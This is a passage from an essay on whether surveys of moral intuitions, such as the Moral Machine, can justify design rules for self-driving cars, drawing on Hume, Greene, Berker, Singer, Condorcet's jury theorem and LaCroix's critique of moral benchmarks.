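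Who answers the survey also matters. Goodall recommends questions that the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson devised for judging risks, such as whether the people exposed to a risk benefit from it, know about it and have a say in it. In the overtaking example, passengers save time while cyclists face much of the danger. A survey that reported only an average could hide that most cyclists rejected the rule.

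Tolmeijer and colleagues would rather ask people what they find unacceptable, since people are unlikely to agree on what is right. This approach suits a regulator who wants to set limits, such as a minimum gap when overtaking, and let engineers choose among the designs that respect them. She would still need crash data and engineering tests to find out what gap would prevent deaths, because the public can't tell her that.

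A survey is least realistic when it asks which particular person a car should hit. The right response in a real crash would depend on how accurate the car's detections were likely to be, how hard it could still brake and how likely each person was to survive, all of which change from moment to moment. A public preference for saving one child over two elderly people doesn't tell a designer how to handle most of these factors, although philosophers may still find it useful for testing moral principles.

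## Is a widely shared intuition evidence of what is right?

Suppose researchers ran a nearly perfect survey. Everyone in a representative sample understood a realistic question and had time to think about it, and 90% agreed on the answer, both at first and a month later. A designer would know what people think her machine should do, but she would still need a reason to believe that they are right, or some other reason to do what they want.

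### Crossing from "is" to "ought"

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker warned designers against inferring what is right solely from how things are. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume had noticed writers making this inference without explaining it. In a valid argument, the conclusion must be true if the premises are, and facts about opinion alone never guarantee a moral conclusion. An argument from a survey result to a moral conclusion therefore also needs a moral premise to be valid.

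In one of Bigman and Gray's studies, 92.6% of the American participants wanted self-driving cars to ignore sex when deciding whom to save. If those participants were typical, a designer could argue as follows:

- Survey finding: More than nine in ten people want self-driving cars to ignore sex.
- Moral premise: Designers ought to make a car treat each personal feature in the way that more than nine in ten people want.
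- Design rule: Designers ought to make self-driving cars ignore sex.

This argument is valid, since nobody can consistently accept both premises and reject the rule. The designer needs the moral premise to get from a fact about opinion to an instruction, but no survey can establish that premise. If another survey found that 95% of people accepted it, that would be another fact about what people think, and the designer would need a further moral premise to use it.

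The premise is also too strong. If more than nine in ten people wanted cars to put one ethnic group first, the premise would require designers to build such cars. A more careful version might require designers to follow overwhelming agreement unless prejudice explains it or following it would violate somebody's rights. That version is easier to accept but, as with CREP's screening, somebody has to decide what counts as prejudice.

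Bergmann and colleagues used their driving experiment more modestly, to see which considerations people recognise and which moral theory best fits those considerations. They relied on the theories for moral conclusions.

### Can an experiment discredit an intuition?

Greene's brain-scanning research led him to a dual-process theory of moral judgment. In his theory, quick emotional reactions tend to produce deontological judgments, on which some acts are wrong even when they would do the most good. Slower reasoning tends to produce consequentialist judgments, which depend only on outcomes. Greene thought this gave people a reason to distrust the emotional reactions, and the philosopher Peter Singer agreed in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005). Singer pointed out that for most of human evolution people could only kill one another at close range, so the thought of pushing a man off a footbridge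 provokes an emotional reaction that the thought of flipping a railway switch does not. He saw no moral importance in whether a way of killing was available a million years ago.

In *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009), the philosopher Selim Berker denied that the brain scans support any such conclusion. To show that emotions mislead people about morality, one would already need to know some of the right answers. Pointing to evolution doesn't help, because evolution presumably also shaped people's consequentialist judgments and their ability to do mathematics. Berker thought the best argument Greene and Singer could make was that the emotional reactions depend on how personal a harm is, and that this makes no moral difference, so the reactions depend on something irrelevant.

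Greene and Singer reached the claim about moral relevance by reflection rather than from brain scans. Berker concluded that the neuroscience added nothing to their argument, which would be just as plausible without the word "emotional".

In *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker*, circulated as work in progress, Greene (2010) agreed that he needed a moral premise but argued that science could still help people reach moral conclusions. Research suggests that the defendant's race affects jury decisions in death-penalty cases. Combined with the premise that juries ought to treat race as irrelevant, this finding implies that some of their decisions are unfair. The research does not support the premise, but without the research people might not know that juries were violating it.

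Greene then made the same kind of argument about trolley cases. His team had asked separate groups of people about four versions of the footbridge case, in which someone kills a man to save five others.

| How the man ends up on the track | Participants who found it acceptable |
|---|---|
| Someone pushes him by hand | 31% |
| Someone pushes him with a pole | 33% |
| Someone drops him through a trapdoor, using a switch beside him | 59% |
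| Someone drops him through a trapdoor, using a switch elsewhere | 63% |

People's judgments depended on whether the killer used the force of his own muscles. Whether he touched the man or stood close to him made no significant difference. Yet hardly anyone thinks that muscle power affects whether a killing is acceptable. If it doesn't, people's answers to such cases are at least somewhat unreliable.

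Berker objected that participants who doubted the plan would work were also more likely to condemn it. Greene replied that his team had measured those doubts and adjusted for them. The adjustment reduced the difference between the ordinary switch and footbridge cases by only about 10%.

Greene was right that an experiment can be important to a moral argument, and his method is useful to designers because it does not rely on how many people share a judgment. In the experiments by Frank and colleagues, for instance, people who imagined being a self-driving car's passenger were much more willing to kill a pedestrian when the passenger sat in the back seat. A designer who thinks the passenger's seat is morally irrelevant has a reason to distrust those answers, however many people gave them.

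The method is less good at showing which answers are right. If pushing and dropping are morally alike, people should judge them alike, but they could do so by condemning both. Greene blamed the deontological judgments, because consequentialists count lives and ignore muscle power. Berker replied that consequentialists may be overlooking something that matters, such as the fact that the man who dies is a separate person who gains nothing from the rescue of the five. Deciding which side is mistaken requires a view about what matters morally, which is what the two sides disagreed about in the first place.

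Greene (2014), in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, still maintained that a better understanding of moral psychology favours certain forms of consequentialism. He argued that people should trust conscious reasoning over automatic emotion when they face unfamiliar problems. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, criticises this notion of unfamiliarity. The notion would be hard to apply to self-driving cars, because the technology is new but people have long had to decide whether to endanger one person to rescue several.

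### Why agreement might count as evidence

If intuitions were worthless as evidence, we would also lose a common way of testing moral theories. Philosophers have often argued against utilitarianism by describing a sheriff who can prevent a lynch mob from killing several innocent people only by framing one innocent man. Utilitarianism seems to recommend framing him, but most people are sure that this would be wrong, and these philosophers conclude that utilitarianism is false. Anyone who accepts their argument is using an intuition as evidence.

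Knight explains in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so there is little choice but to justify them by appealing to human judgments of some kind. Philosophers can still disagree about which judgments to use, but if they rely on their own intuitions, they need a reason to disregard everybody else's.

Agreement across cultures may make an intuition stronger evidence of what is right. Savulescu and colleagues note that philosophers often give an intuition more weight if people from different cultures share it and nobody has shown it to be biased. Visitors to the Moral Machine from all three cultural clusters preferred to save more lives. A local law or religion might explain that preference in one country, but it could not explain why all three clusters share it.

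Agreement on a moral view is evidence that the view is right only if people would be more likely to agree on it if it were right than if it were wrong. Suppose someone thinks that a rule has a 50% chance of being right, and that people across the world would agree on it with a probability of 80% if it were right and 40% if it were wrong. On learning that they do agree, she should raise her estimate to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or about 67%. If she thought the probability of agreement was 80% either way, her estimate should stay at 50%.

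### Singer's case against intuitions

Singer thinks people would often agree whether or not they were right. In earlier work, which Savulescu and colleagues quote, he suggested that our particular moral judgments probably come "from discarded religious systems, from warped views of sex and bodily functions" or from customs that once helped groups survive. In *Ethics and Intuitions* he gives the examples of abortion, suicide and voluntary euthanasia. Someone who no longer believes in Christianity may still have strong feelings about these because her parents and teachers were believers, or had learned from believers.

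A nearly universal intuition can be a prejudice. Savulescu and colleagues point out that people once widely agreed that women should be subordinate to men and that heretics deserved punishment. Singer would also give little weight to agreement between cultures, because an intuition that people everywhere share may show only that they have a common evolutionary history.

An intuition with a disreputable origin can still be correct. Greene illustrates this with a half-brother and half-sister who meet as adults and fall in love. Both have been sterilized. Many people are disgusted by their relationship, and the disgust may have evolved because the children of close relatives often inherit diseases. That danger is absent here, and Greene adds the moral premise that a danger to our ancestors is irrelevant to an act that causes no similar harm today. Even then, he concludes only that we have no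 reason to think the relationship wrong if it does no harm overall and nobody can justify condemning it without appealing to the same intuition.

Designers can apply this test to the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine. The preference for children may partly be an evolved urge to protect the young. But other arguments also support it, such as that a child stands to lose more years of life, so an evolutionary explanation would not refute it. The preference for people over pets was stronger still, and German law gives human life the highest priority. Savulescu and colleagues think future generations might nonetheless regard putting humans before animals as a prejudice. To defend the preference, a designer would need to name something about people that makes their deaths worse, such as their plans for their lives, and check that it isn't just another way of saying that they are human.

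Singer's argument would lead to scepticism if it discredited every intuition, since utilitarianism also rests on a basic judgment about what is good. He therefore makes an exception for judgments with a rational basis. He thinks the intuition that one death is a lesser tragedy than five is rational, because it doesn't seem to be a product of evolution. Berker finds this hard to believe. Singer admits that it is not easy to explain what makes a moral judgment rational, and that sorting judgments this way is a large and difficult task. Until someone completes it, designers can't use origins alone to decide which intuitions to discard.

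### What Condorcet's theorem says about large surveys

With a survey as large as the Moral Machine, it is tempting to think that so many people could hardly be wrong. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, worked out when this kind of reasoning succeeds. His jury theorem applies to a question with two possible answers, one of them right. Each voter has the same probability, p, of choosing the right answer, and the voters are independent, meaning that one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. With 101 voters, the probability that the majority is right is

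P = Σₖ C(101, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 51 to 101

Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from 101. The sum covers every result in which at least 51 voters are right.

| Number of voters | Majority right if each is right 55% of the time | Majority right if each is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57% | 43% |
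| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

If each person is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large group will almost always be right, and if each is slightly more likely to be wrong, the majority will almost always be wrong. Researchers can't tell from the survey which is the case. If 55% of respondents want a self-driving car to swerve, that majority could be right or wrong. Researchers can measure weather forecasters' accuracy by checking the next day's weather, but no later event reveals whether the car should have swerved.

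Independence is just as important. Suppose people are right 65% of the time on three out of four moral questions, but share a prejudice on the fourth and are right only 25% of the time. Their average is 0.75 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 55%, the same as in the middle column of the table. But a majority of 101 people would be right only about 75% of the time, because it would nearly always be right on the first three questions and nearly always wrong on the fourth. Adding another 40 million people would not help, because they would have the same prejudice, and the larger majority would make the wrong answer look more certain.

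People who learned their views from the same source are not independent either. If 101 people repeat the majority opinion of three teachers, who are each right 55% of the time, they will be right 57% of the time, as if only three people had voted.

Agreement between different cultures is stronger evidence than agreement within one, because separate traditions are less likely to have copied each other's errors. Still, the website's visitors all had internet access, and most were probably at ease with video games. They also saw the same pictures and chose between the same two options, so an error caused by the survey's format could easily have affected visitors in every country.

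### Are philosophers better judges?

If ordinary people's intuitions are unreliable, designers might consult philosophers instead. Savulescu and colleagues accept that philosophers may have more refined intuitions, but doubt that they are immune to framing. Cecchini and colleagues, for example, got opposite answers from ethicists who read their traffic stories and ethicists who watched them. The gap between the ratings of obedient and disobedient drivers shifted by about three points on a ten-point scale, although showing a driver's act on film doesn't make it better or worse.

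An animation may show things that a written story leaves out, such as how close the other cars were, so the comparison doesn't test framing alone. It also doesn't show that ethicists are as easily swayed as everyone else, because no group of untrained people both read and watched the stories under the same conditions.

Defenders of expertise can also argue that quick ratings test the wrong skill. A mathematician may be no better than an engineer at guessing whether a conjecture is true, but she is much better at finding a mistake in the proof. Philosophers likewise spend most of their time drawing distinctions and looking for counterexamples, and other philosophers then criticize the results for years. Berker describes a case in which philosophers used these skills to notice that many of the dilemmas in Greene's early brain-scanning studies did not test what they were supposed to test. Guy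 Kahane and Nicholas Shackel had five moral philosophers examine the dilemmas, and a majority thought that only five of the 19 "personal" ones used in both of the original experiments set a deontological option against a consequentialist one.

Philosophers' skill at careful reasoning is a good reason to have them review a survey before anyone answers it. It is a weaker reason to let them settle the answers, because their reasoning still depends on starting points that may reflect their own unusual backgrounds. Under the assumptions of Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority of 11 independent experts who were each right 70% of the time would be right about 92% of the time, more often than a majority of 101 members of the public who were each right 55% of the time. But nobody knows whether moral philosophers are right 70% of the time, and their judgments are not very independent, because they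 have read the same books and discussed the same trolley cases.

### Dilemmas without an answer key

Computer scientists often measure progress with a benchmark, a set of test questions and a way to score the answers. A program that recognises images might label 85% of a standard set of photographs correctly. Some researchers have tested ethical machines similarly, using the majority's answers to moral dilemmas in place of correct labels. Delphi's accuracy score, for instance, measured its agreement with crowdworkers.

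LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that treating a widely shared intuition as evidence of what is right is a category mistake. He says philosophers invent dilemmas to find out what our intuitions respond to. They change a detail, see whether the intuition changes and look for a principle that would explain the difference. Philippa Foot used the runaway tram to discuss abortion because readers were less likely to have firm opinions about trams. She proposed that duties not to harm people usually outweigh duties to help them. In LaCroix's view, such a case can establish at most that if people have certain intuitions, a particular principle explains them. Dilemmas have "no right answer by design", so a majority's answers can't be treated as the correct ones.

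He also worries that if researchers accepted a set of dilemmas as a standard test, a manufacturer could advertise its car as ethical because it had scored well. A high score would show only that the car's choices matched the judgments of a certain group of people.

LaCroix is too quick to infer from the purpose of dilemmas that they have no answers. A hard problem that a teacher sets to see how her students reason can still have a solution. Philosophers who use cases as counterexamples also have to assume that some of those cases have answers. The sheriff's story counts against utilitarianism only if framing an innocent man really is wrong. But a hard dilemma whose answer nobody can verify is no more useful for scoring a machine than one with no answer, so this objection does not undermine his warning about benchmarks.

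Someone who doesn't believe in objective moral facts might reply that public agreement is the best standard available. LaCroix accepts that survey data would then be the right tool, but thinks the reply misses his point that researchers tend to present a measure of opinion as a measure of ethics. They could largely fix this by stating what the score measures, such as agreement with 500 adults in Ohio.

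Other tests don't require an answer to a contested dilemma. Every serious moral theory implies that a car should hit an empty parked van rather than a pedestrian, other things being equal. A car that failed such cases would clearly be faulty, although passing them would not show that it behaved well in harder ones. Designers can also change one detail of a case at a time, as philosophers do. If changing only the pedestrian's sex changes the car's path, they have found a problem without knowing which path was right. This still assumes that sex is morally irrelevant, but that premise is far less contentious than an answer to the dilemma.

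### Public opinion as a source of legitimacy

A government can have good reason to follow public opinion even when it thinks the public is mistaken. Suppose a town's residents want self-driving cars to stop at every pedestrian crossing, even empty ones. The transport regulator has studied the crash data and believes this will cause delays without preventing any injuries. But the residents will have to live with the rule, and they may be entitled to slower roads than the regulator would like. Their preference has some weight because the streets are theirs, whether or not it is evidence about safety.

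Savulescu and colleagues count public support as a reason to adopt a policy. They add that a law most people dislike can still be legitimate if the public helped make it, for example by electing the legislators. They think public attitudes should count for much more where reasonable people disagree about the ethics than where there is a consensus.

The features that make a survey good evidence of what is right are often different from those that give it democratic authority. A designer would see this if she learned more about the people who answered her questions.

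| What she learns | The answers as evidence of what is right | The answers as a source of legitimacy |
|---|---|---|
| The respondents live in other countries | As good as before, and perhaps better if their cultures differ | Very weak, because they have no say over her country's roads |
| They all learned their view from the same religious teaching | Weaker, because their judgments are not independent | Unchanged, because believers have the same rights as other citizens |
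| Nobody told them that a machine would act on their answers | Much the same | Much weaker |
| Their answers change with the wording | Weaker | Weaker, because it is unclear what they want |

The Moral Machine's worldwide reach therefore helps only in finding out what is right. Agreement between visitors from Brazil and Japan may be evidence about ethics, but it gives neither group authority over traffic in Germany. A vote by German citizens would have that authority, even if every voter had grown up with the same prejudices.

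Legitimacy also has limits. If the residents of the same town wanted cars to protect locals before tourists, the regulator could not justify the rule by saying that the streets belong to the residents, because the rule would shift danger to tourists, who had no vote. But she could let the residents decide how long they are willing to wait at an empty crossing, since they will do most of the waiting.
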